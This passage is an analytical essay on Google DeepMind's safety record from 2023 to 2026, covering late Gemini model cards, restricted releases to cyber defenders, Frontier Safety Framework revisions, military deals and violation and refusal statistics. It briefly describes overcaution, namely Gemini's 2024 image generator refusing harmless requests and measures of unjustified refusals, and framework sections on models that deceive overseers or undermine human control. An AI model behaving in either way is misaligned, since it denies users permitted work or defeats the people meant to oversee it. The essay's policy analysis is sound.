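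A one-time change explains this pattern better than Google's rank does. The timing fits both the European Union's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and the criticism of Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring and summer. The dates alone can't separate the effects of the two. The sources also don't date the first safety documents for Gemini 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0, so the comparison has no baseline from the first two years after ChatGPT. Without one, it can't show whether 22 days was slow by Google's earlier standards.

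Argon's 13-day gap also overstates the delay for most people, because only a vetted group could use the model during that time. Google published the card on the day it let in everyone else. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days before Google published any safety document about it.

The difference is larger still for the more detailed documents. Google published the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro without results from tests for dangerous capabilities, writing that a report on those was "coming soon". The results were in the version updated on 9 May, so the public waited up to 45 days for them. A full technical report followed in late June, about three months after the release. For Argon, Google published the full report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the day of the general release. It is more than 90 pages long and includes sections on testing by outsiders. Google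 published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the same day, so Anca Dragan was still writing publicly about safety for Google after the August reorganisation.

### What Google had promised

The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned promises that Google had made voluntarily. In July 2023, at a meeting that the Biden administration convened at the White House, Google and other leading AI companies agreed to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the best then available. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote what the reports had to contain:

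- the safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where a company could responsibly disclose them
- limits on performance that affect what people should use the model for
- the model's effects on society, such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave

In October 2023 Google also committed to a G7 code of conduct that asks companies to report publicly on what their systems can and can't do.

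Google made the third promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It agreed to be open about how it carried out its safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. The companies that signed also agreed to give their home governments the details they couldn't publish, and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics took part in assessing the risks.

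None of the passages Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline. The White House promise applies to a "public" release, and that word mattered when Google called its new model a preview.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after Brin's memo about the "final race", and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It therefore seemed to be the kind of model that the White House promise covered, but Google released it without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published them, and Fortune ran Nolan and Kahn's article, which reported that Google had apparently violated the promises.

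The card that Google published on 16 April was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google described the model as a preview and said it would publish a more detailed report when it made the final version fully available. It said it would publish such a report "once per model family".

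This argument has some merit. A preview can change, and a long report on it may soon be out of date. Google did release a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May. It also placed some limits on what people could do with the preview.

A person who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from a preview as easily as from a finished product. Google was already offering the model through AI Studio and Google Labs, and had said it was making it widely available to American college students. Because Google decides when a preview ends, a promise to report at full release lets the company set its own deadline. Google also changed the March version's label from "Preview" to "Experimental" after the May update, to tell the two versions apart.

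Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He thought the results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or even by the time it published the card. The other possibility he saw was that Google had finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until every user had the model.

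Google's statement of 2 April only partly addresses the first possibility. It mentions "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. In the May card, Google uses these terms for checks on the model's general behaviour, including whether it follows the content policies, and describes the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework separately. The statement therefore supports the claim that Google had tested product safety, but does not establish that it had finished its frontier risk evaluations.

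Google's policy did not require it to finish the tests before releasing Gemini 2.5. Its framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless mitigations are in place, and an alert threshold well below each one. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level too. Google wrote in the May model card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. By that reasoning, Google could release 2.5 before testing it, though it doesn't say in the card when it tested 2.5.

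The tests then found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model was still below the critical level and said it would test more often and speed up its mitigations. The safety buffer may have worked as intended, but anyone who relied on Google's public documents could have used the model for weeks without knowing it had reached the threshold.

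The dates are consistent with two explanations for the late reports. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed commercial pressure. She told Fortune that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later, but that AI companies treated their products this way. Nolan and Kahn also point to politics. The Trump administration had withdrawn Biden's executive order on AI and promised lighter regulation, so by spring 2025 a company risked less by publishing late than a year earlier.

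The dispute resumed in August 2025, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI, an activist group. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the letter called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and complained that the card had no real detail about outside testing. The lawmakers asked Google to:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
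- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say exactly when they did so

Meeting the first request would have prevented Google from postponing a report on a public model by calling it an unfinished preview. Meeting the third would have shown whether the testing came before the release.

Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that outside testers check its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. The August reply, five months after the release, answered this only for the British institute, and Nolan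 gives no dates for the tests.

Google's denial is defensible on the wording of the White House promise, which set no deadline and left room to argue about what counts as a public release. It is much weaker when judged by the promise's purpose, because a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and Google published its full report about three months after people had started using this one. The complaint about outside testers is the stronger one under the Seoul commitments, because Google had promised to explain the testers' role and didn't do so for months.

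### Publishing late and testing badly

The lag between a model's release and its safety report measures how promptly a company disclosed its testing, not how carefully it tested. A company could test for months and publish the results late, or rush the tests and publish on release day.

The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the lag between a release and its safety report can be a misleading measure of safety practice. Google dated this version 6 May and updated the model card on 9 May, a lag of about 3 days, compared with 22 for the March version. But Google had done less testing on it. It repeated only some of the cyberattack tests and entered "N/A" for weapons, automating AI research and deceptive behaviour. Of the standard release tests, it reported only the one for child safety. Google reasoned that the March results still applied, which is plausible for a small update six weeks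 later.

A company can also shorten the lag by publishing a less detailed model card, which wouldn't make anyone safer. The most useful data would be the time from a model's first complete version to its release, along with the date of each test. The lawmakers asked for part of this. Without it, a long lag shows that outsiders couldn't check Google's work in time, which is a real problem, but it isn't evidence that the work was poor.

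### The restricted releases of Gemini 4

In autumn 2026 Google published earlier and also gave its two strongest models a restricted release at first. A restricted release makes a model available only to selected outside users, before or instead of the public.

Argon went to vetted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September through the Fairwind programme. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) both report that these users got it without the guardrails against cyberattack. The restricted release therefore gave a more dangerous version of the model to far fewer people. This makes sense for defence, because a hospital's security team can look for flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool.

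On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers. Consumers needed a paid Pro or Ultra subscription to use it in the Gemini app, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026). The version with looser cyber guardrails stayed restricted to approved customers, according to Google Cloud's *Google models*.

Google released Carbon in the same way. Defenders got it from 28 October, and on 10 November Google opened it to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, which costs at least $100 a month in the United States. Most Gemini users still had no access. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that access in Google Search was also limited to adults.

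Hydrogen came out on 12 November with no restricted period. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, it had a free tier for developers, so they could use a model adapted from Carbon for free 15 days after the first defenders got Carbon. Neon, the fourth model in seven weeks, went to paying users on its first day, 18 November, whereas Argon and Carbon had gone to Fairwind's defenders before the public. The defenders were to get first access only to a security version of Neon, over the following days, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*.

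Carbon is the strongest evidence that Google put safety ahead of speed. By its own account in Franzen, Google held back the top-ranked model in the world to gather feedback and improve the guardrails. It kept the model closed to most customers for 13 days, and rivals overtook it within three weeks. A company that cared only about revenue would have been reluctant to give up so much of such a short lead.

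However, Google chose when to announce Carbon. If the guardrails were not going to be ready before 10 November, Google could have kept quiet until then, or it could have announced the model in October, taken first place in the rankings and let a few defenders use it in the meantime. The second option would bring better publicity, and the restricted release would give some people early access without delaying anyone else's. To tell whether the restriction did delay the general release, one would need to know when Google could have sold the model safely and when it would have sold it without the restriction.

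Argon and Carbon each spent exactly 13 days in restricted release, from a Wednesday to a Tuesday, which suggests that Google planned the dates in advance. If Google had opened each model as soon as its guardrails were good enough, equal waits would be something of a coincidence, since Carbon was better at finding and exploiting flaws. A planned schedule can still protect people by giving defenders a fixed head start, but it suggests that the feedback had little effect on the date. Two cases are too few to be sure. Thirteen days is also short compared with the two months that Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer for commercial reasons.

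Anthropic had restricted a model before Google used Fairwind in September. It previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026 and kept that class of model, its most powerful, from the public for about two months. Fortune reported on 9 June that Anthropic had released the first model of that class to the public. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing for Carbon, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. By that autumn, a company that gave everyone such a powerful model on the first day would have looked careless beside Anthropic and might have annoyed the government.

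Some events in spring 2025 fit the prediction that Google weakens its precautions when its rivals weaken theirs, just as it strengthens them when its rivals do. Before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late. Meta's card for Llama 4 came out at about the same time as Google's later model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and was about as short. But OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini within a day of their release that April, so Google was not simply matching its main rival.

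The restrictions may also have a cause other than imitation. Several laboratories built models that could find serious flaws in software within the same year, and each could sensibly have decided on its own to give defenders access first. Imitation would be the better explanation if Google dropped the precaution soon after its rivals did. Google still restricted the version with the most dangerous abilities, although Neon might look like a first step toward dropping the precaution.

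Google's safety documentation is weaker for the later models. None of the sources mentions a full safety report for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon, although Carbon is better than Argon at cyberattack. If Google still publishes one full report per model family, the Argon report may be the only one for Gemini 4. Bankston warned in April 2025 that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to fields such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. By November 2026 Google had cybersecurity versions of three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon and Neon. The Argon report does have a section on Fairwind, so Google has not ignored the restricted version of that model. But Google released three more models within six weeks of that report, and at that pace the model a report covers can soon be less capable than others on sale.

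## Written safety rules and military use

Google has two sets of written rules on severe harm from its AI. The Frontier Safety Framework covers dangerous capabilities in its models, and the AI Principles, which date from 2018, cover what Google will use AI for. Google has rewritten both since ChatGPT's release. Anyone can compare the old and new wording, so the rules are firmer evidence than a leaked memo, but they don't show whether Google kept its promises.

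### Four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and lists three revisions since, the latest from April 2026. All four versions rely on critical capability levels, and Google draws up a response plan when a model crosses the alert threshold below one of them.

| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
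|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattack, faster AI research | Adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment; drops autonomy | Adds harmful manipulation; makes misalignment "illustrative only" | Merges misalignment with AI research; adds lower "tracked" levels |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Google "would" pause or add protocols | The plan "may involve" a pause | No mention of a pause; no outside release without an approved safety case | As in 3.0, with some checks at the tracked levels too |
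| Who approves | Not stated | Names three councils as examples | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Link to other developers | "Prevailing industry safeguards" | Adoption "may depend" on others | Compares Google's safeguards with those on rival models | As in 3.0 |

Google's treatment of models that might escape human control has changed the most. In version 1.0, the autonomy level described a model that could acquire money and rent hardware to run copies of itself. Google dropped this level in version 2.0 and explained in a footnote that a new section on deceptive alignment (AI systems purposefully undermining human control) covered most of the advanced risk. Seven months later, it made that section "illustrative only" and attached no release conditions to it. So until April 2026, no release depended directly on whether a model could evade its overseers.

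Version 3.1 partly repaired this. Google introduced two tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns stealth and a model's awareness of its own situation. When a model reaches that level, Google promises periodic risk assessments that cover risky uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. This is the first version to deal firmly with the danger from internal coding agents. Google also removed a higher level, for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. The only response it had planned for that level was more research.

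Several thresholds have become harder for outsiders to check. In version 1.0, one level applied to a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 made the level stricter by lowering the example to a doubling of AI progress. In version 3.0, Google replaced the number with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model now reaches this level only after the acceleration has happened.

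Google has weakened its promise to pause too. In version 1.0 of its safety framework, it wrote that if a model crossed an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or would add protocols such as more precise tests. The second option already allowed Google to continue. In version 2.0, a plan "may involve" a pause, and version 3.0 doesn't mention one. Google had separately promised in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds, and rewriting the framework did not cancel that promise.

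Google DeepMind's rules on releases, set out in its Frontier Safety Framework, became stricter over the same period. The first version was about six pages long and mostly described plans. Google had not yet decided which protections each capability level required. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the framework soon after it appeared. In version 2.0, Google required a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptably low, for every misuse level a model reached. An internal body had to approve the safety case before "general availability", which Google defined as a public release for production use without significant restrictions. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a month after version 2.0, probably didn't count as general availability.

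Version 3.0 extended the requirement to every release outside Google. Version 3.1 added that Google tests for critical capabilities before it first deploys a new frontier model externally, which closes most of the gap that the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed. Google may still skip those tests for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the remaining risk. This exception might cover an early release through Fairwind, despite the missing guardrails against cyberattack.

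It is unclear who would make these decisions. In version 2.0, Google named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that might approve a response plan. Google removed the names in version 3.0, and the governance section in version 3.1 is one paragraph long. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the tracked levels and the tougher security standard but called the governance section thin. The section doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. This omission has mattered more since August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took the final say on the laboratory's major decisions, because outsiders cannot tell whether a safety council could overrule him.

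### Clauses about other developers

If competition drives how cautious Google is, its rules might tie its safeguards to those of other companies. Version 1.0 of the rules did so only loosely. For one level of protection, Google promised "prevailing industry safeguards", meaning whatever safeguards other developers normally used.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) went much further, stating that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition applied to the whole framework, not only to its most expensive measures. Three weeks later, Brin told staff that the final race to AGI was under way.

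Google had a serious argument for the clause, which was that some precautions do little good unless everyone takes them. The clearest example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If Google spends heavily to guard a model that could help design a pathogen, while a rival guards an equally capable one poorly, a thief will steal the rival's. When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it hoped to help establish common standards and called the Seoul commitments an important step towards them. A conditional promise might even encourage rivals to take precautions if they believed Google would do the same.

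But a company that was behind its competitors could also use the sentence to justify dropping a precaution as soon as one of them dropped it. Google didn't say how many companies had to fall short, by how much, or who would judge. The argument about theft also doesn't justify putting a condition on the whole framework. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is useful whatever other companies do, because Google can't guard against an ability it hasn't found.

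Google deleted the sentence in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It kept the more modest statement that some measures work only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. In the same revision, however, it added or loosened other clauses that compare its safeguards with those of other developers. Four remain in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

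- When Google decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough for a release, it may consider other public models. If they "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk.
- Google may accept security below the recommended level if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models.
- Google may lower the recommended level itself for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.
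- For a model that can fully automate AI research, Google recommends very strong security but writes that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

Version 3.0 weakened the third clause in September 2025. Version 2.0 had used a comparison with widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", so there had to be at least some sign that those models were harmless. Since then, it has been enough that other companies protect their models less well.

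The clause on releases is sound for a single decision, because someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from an unguarded public model gains little from a second model of equal ability. But the reasoning works badly when several companies use it. If one company releases a poorly protected model, a second can cite it as a reason to relax its own protections, and a third can then cite both. The second model may also help an attacker where the first one failed.

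The clause also gives Google more freedom when it is behind its competitors. The first company to reach a dangerous capability can't cite an equally capable public model, but later companies can. Google would have found this argument harder to use in late October 2026, when it ranked first in the model rankings, than in early September, when it ranked seventh. A race model would predict a rule like this, whatever Google intended.

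Still, the comparison is only one of five considerations that Google DeepMind lists for misuse, alongside how well the safeguards work and how many people will have access. It isn't on the corresponding list for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025. The framework doesn't mention any case in which Google has relied on the clause.

Google was behind its rivals in both February and September 2025, so its position in the race doesn't explain why it dropped the broader sentence. Between those months, the European Union published detailed rules that would apply to both Google and its rivals.

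### What SB 53 and the European code require

California's SB 53 became law a week after version 3.0 came out and has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers such as Google to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any outside involvement in them. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers.

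The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Google signed the code of practice published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must send the AI Office a report on each model the duties cover, and they may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. This last requirement restores a form of the pause that Google had removed from its own safety rules.

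The code seems to have shaped the framework. Google added harmful manipulation to the framework two months after the code was published, and used the European term "systemic risk" in its new section on updates. In August, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example framework based mainly on the code. In that example, a developer identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether to accept them. Google's version 3.0, published 40 days later, follows the same order. When they announced it, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it "our most comprehensive approach yet". In this case, a legal duty explains the additions better than competition or goodwill does.

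A legal penalty can change whether a company cuts corners on safety. In the earlier example, two companies each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both skimp on safety. If only one skimps, it gets 5 and its careful rival gets 0, so both will skimp. Now suppose skimping carries an expected penalty of 1.5. If its rival is careful, a company gets 3.5 by skimping and 4 by being careful. If its rival skimps, it gets −0.5 by skimping and 0 by being careful. Each company now does better by being careful whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

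The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and both could be small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Alphabet, with 2025 revenue of about $400 billion, takes in that much in less than two minutes. SB 53 probably works more through publicity and the risk of an investigation than through fines. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Alphabet, and the European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

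SB 53 holds a company to its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise, so a specific promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal duties, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google has not. If the framework is also Google's compliance document, its lawyers have a reason to write "appropriate governance function" instead of naming a council. That could explain some of the lost detail, though Google may have decided that a doubling of AI progress was the wrong measure.

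The new duties weaken the argument that Google would fall behind if it alone were careful. California also requires OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the AI Act covers any developer that offers such a model in Europe, including Chinese developers. A company can still compete by writing a less demanding framework, but ignoring the one it has published is now illegal.

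### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

The Frontier Safety Framework does not limit what a government customer may do with Gemini. It defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, which does not cover a defence ministry using the model under contract. Google's limits on military work were in its AI Principles.

Google adopted those principles in response to staff protests in 2018 over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage to help choose targets. Several employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). That June, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated international norms, and uses that broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said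 it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

Google removed the list of banned uses on 4 February 2025, the same day it published version 2.0 of the framework. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post that described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supported national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and require that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

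Google itself gave competition as a reason, but it meant competition between countries. This pressure is different from ChatGPT taking users away from Google Search, and Google might have felt it even without a commercial rival. The two can overlap, since a company that wants defence contracts benefits from arguing that democracies need its help. The Trump administration had also taken office two weeks earlier, which gave every large technology company a reason to seem cooperative.

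Because Google replaced the 2018 ban with a balancing test, managers no longer have to show that a project isn't a weapon when an employee objects that it is. They can agree that it is a weapon and argue that the benefits outweigh the harms.

Some of the laboratory's staff tried to regain influence by unionising. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London employees were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the dropped pledge and Google's ties to the Israeli military. In Britain, a union recognised through the legal procedure has the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. This would not have given staff a veto over military customers, so their bid depended on public pressure and the threat of industrial action.

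### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

On Monday 27 April 2026, Google employees sent Pichai an open letter urging him to refuse classified military work. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke the next day. The Next Web counts more than 580 signatures, and other outlets give figures from 560 to more than 600. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), the deal amended an existing contract. It lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

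The agreement advises against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, and a Google spokesperson repeated that position in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). But these limits are advisory, and the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Google gave up control over how the military ultimately uses its models. The remaining limit is the law, so the government could widen the permitted uses by changing or reinterpreting the law.

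Google did not back down as it had in 2018. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract on the day it became public. In September his division took over the team that tests Gemini for weapons risks. About 0.3% of Google's roughly 190,000 employees signed the letter, though a small group can matter if its members are hard to replace. The safety researcher Alex Turner resigned over the contract.

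In February of the same year, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites. So it still distinguished between building a particular weapon and selling general access to a model. That distinction is hard to maintain on a classified network, where the customer can use the model for tasks that Google would have declined to build a product for.

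### Anthropic's refusal and the part competition played

Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract that prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government blacklisted the company after it refused to remove those terms. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) dates the blacklisting to February 2026. OpenAI and xAI had agreements for classified use before Google did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

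Competition explains the terms of Google's agreement better than it explains why Google was willing to sign one. Once two rivals had accepted broad terms, the Pentagon had little reason to accept stricter ones from Google, and Anthropic's treatment showed the risk of insisting on them. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies, presenting the deal as something the whole industry was doing. This fits the prediction that Google will weaken its precautions when its rivals weaken theirs, as well as strengthen them when its rivals do.

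But Google had dropped its ban 14 months earlier, before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. It also sells cloud services to governments and would have wanted the Pentagon as a customer even if ChatGPT had never existed. The timing doesn't match Google's place in the model rankings, since it ended the ban while it was catching up and signed the agreement about two months after it had regained first place. If competition influenced these decisions, it was competition for the Pentagon's business.

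Anthropic's refusal also shows that Google had a choice. Anthropic is much smaller and had more to lose from a government blacklist, yet by mid-June it and OpenAI held the top places in the model rankings. Google could have survived the loss of one contract more easily because it had its search and cloud businesses. A blacklist might have hurt Google in other ways, since it sells the government many products besides a chatbot and was fighting antitrust cases that the government had brought. But those risks came from Google's dealings with the government and had little to do with falling behind OpenAI.

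The agreement concerns who may use Gemini and for what. It doesn't cut the budget for alignment research or shorten a test for biological weapons, and a person could support the deal and still want more funding and longer tests. The laboratory lost a safety researcher when Turner resigned, but the terms themselves affect safety work mainly through the safety settings that the government can ask Google to change and through monitoring after release, which Google DeepMind uses to find misuse and update its safety cases. Google may not be able to see how people use the model on a classified network, so it could miss signs that a safeguard had stopped working.

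## Safety tests of Gemini and outside ratings of Google

Anyone can examine the record of Gemini's public use, unlike that of military use on classified networks. The public record includes failures that made the news, Google's own test results and grades from outside organisations.

### Two product failures in 2024

In February 2024, users of Gemini's new image generator asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got Black and Asian people in uniform. The generator also refused many requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Google Search, explained that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless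 requests. Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable and promised better launch reviews and more testing. Gemini began making pictures of people again in late August with a newer image model, first for paying users.

The fault came from Google over-correcting to avoid a biased product. A few hours of trying historical requests would have exposed it, but Google released the feature in haste, and Brin said soon afterwards that it hadn't been tested thoroughly. The number of restrictions would be a misleading measure of product safety in this case, because Gemini had too many of them.

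AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results, went wrong in May 2024 for a different reason. Within days of the American launch, they advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, which came from an old joke on Reddit, and to eat a small rock every day, which came from the satirical website The Onion. Liz Reid, the head of Search, wrote at the end of the month that Google had made more than a dozen changes, including using less satire and fewer forum posts as sources and showing fewer AI answers to nonsensical questions. She added that fewer than one in seven million queries with an AI answer had led to a breach of the content policies, a figure that would not include answers that were badly wrong but broke no policy.

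Haste only partly explains this failure, and over-correction played no role. Google had tested an earlier version with volunteers for about a year. But it then opened access to the general American public at its annual conference, and a slower expansion would have exposed fewer people to the errors.

### How Google counts violations and refusals

The best public evidence on whether Gemini became safer or less safe over time comes from figures in Google's model cards that compare each new model with an older one. Single failures provide little evidence of such a change.

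Google gives the old and new models the same prompts, and an automated grader judges whether each answer breaks the content policies. The policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouraging suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google then subtracts the old model's violation rate from the new one's, so a result of +4 means the new model broke the policies in four more answers per hundred.

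The cards don't give the rates themselves, so a rise of 8.7 points could mean a change from 1% to 9.7% or from 30% to 38.7%.

Google also measures whether a model is too cautious. In 2025 it first scored how well a model followed instructions while remaining safe, and since Gemini 3 it has counted unjustified refusals. The table gives all changes in percentage points. "Image" refers to written answers about pictures the user supplies.

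| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Image violations | Following instructions safely (higher is better) | Unjustified refusals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 1.5 Pro | −7.0 | −0.8 | +4.3 | — |
| 2.5 Pro, May 2025 version | 1.5 Pro | −8.6 | −2.8 | +10.9 | — |
| 2.5 Flash, April 2025 preview | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | +9.6 | +30.1 | — |
| 2.5 Flash, June 2025 general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 | +33.5 | — |
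| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 | — | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 | — | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.1 | −0.3 | — | −0.1 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.2 | 0 | — | +0.8 |

Small changes in these figures mean little, because Google keeps revising the test. In April 2025, Google reported that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a text violation rate 3.6 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. In May, it used a revised test on the same two models and found a reduction of 7.0 points, while the improvement on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. The revision alone changed both results by 3.4 points and the score for following instructions by more than eight. It is therefore safer to compare figures within one model card than across several.

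A model's violation rate can rise because it refuses fewer requests. A model that refused everything would have a rate of zero, but it would be useless. Suppose Google tests a model on 100 requests that sound risky but are allowed, and 100 that its policies forbid. The old model refuses 40 of the allowed requests and 95 of the forbidden ones. Google trains the new model to refuse less often, and it refuses 10 of the allowed requests and 85 of the forbidden ones. The new model therefore answers 30 more allowed requests and 10 more forbidden ones, which raises the violation rate across all 200 requests from 2.5% to 7.5%.

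The grader's mistakes can make the rise look larger than it is. It might flag a scene from a historical novel in which a character voices the prejudices of the time, although the policies allow such scenes. A model that refuses to write the scene avoids the false flag, so a model that refuses less often can appear to break the policies more often.

This trade-off can ease when a model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports both fewer violations in text and images and a 10.4-point drop in unjustified refusals. A month earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had broken the text policies much less often than its predecessor but refused slightly more harmless requests.

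### Whether Gemini became less restrictive after Brin's memo

In his memo of 26 February 2025, Brin complained that Google's products had too many filters. Seven weeks later Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which broke the content policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that text violations were 4.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's in the preview and 8.7 points higher in the general release. Both figures come from the same test, so a change in the grader can't explain the difference.

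Google explained that it had trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions better and that the new models would engage with prompts their predecessors may have wrongly refused. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found them overwhelmingly either false alarms or "not egregious". The real violations mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative writing. In separate tests by evaluators outside the development team, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about as well as its predecessor.

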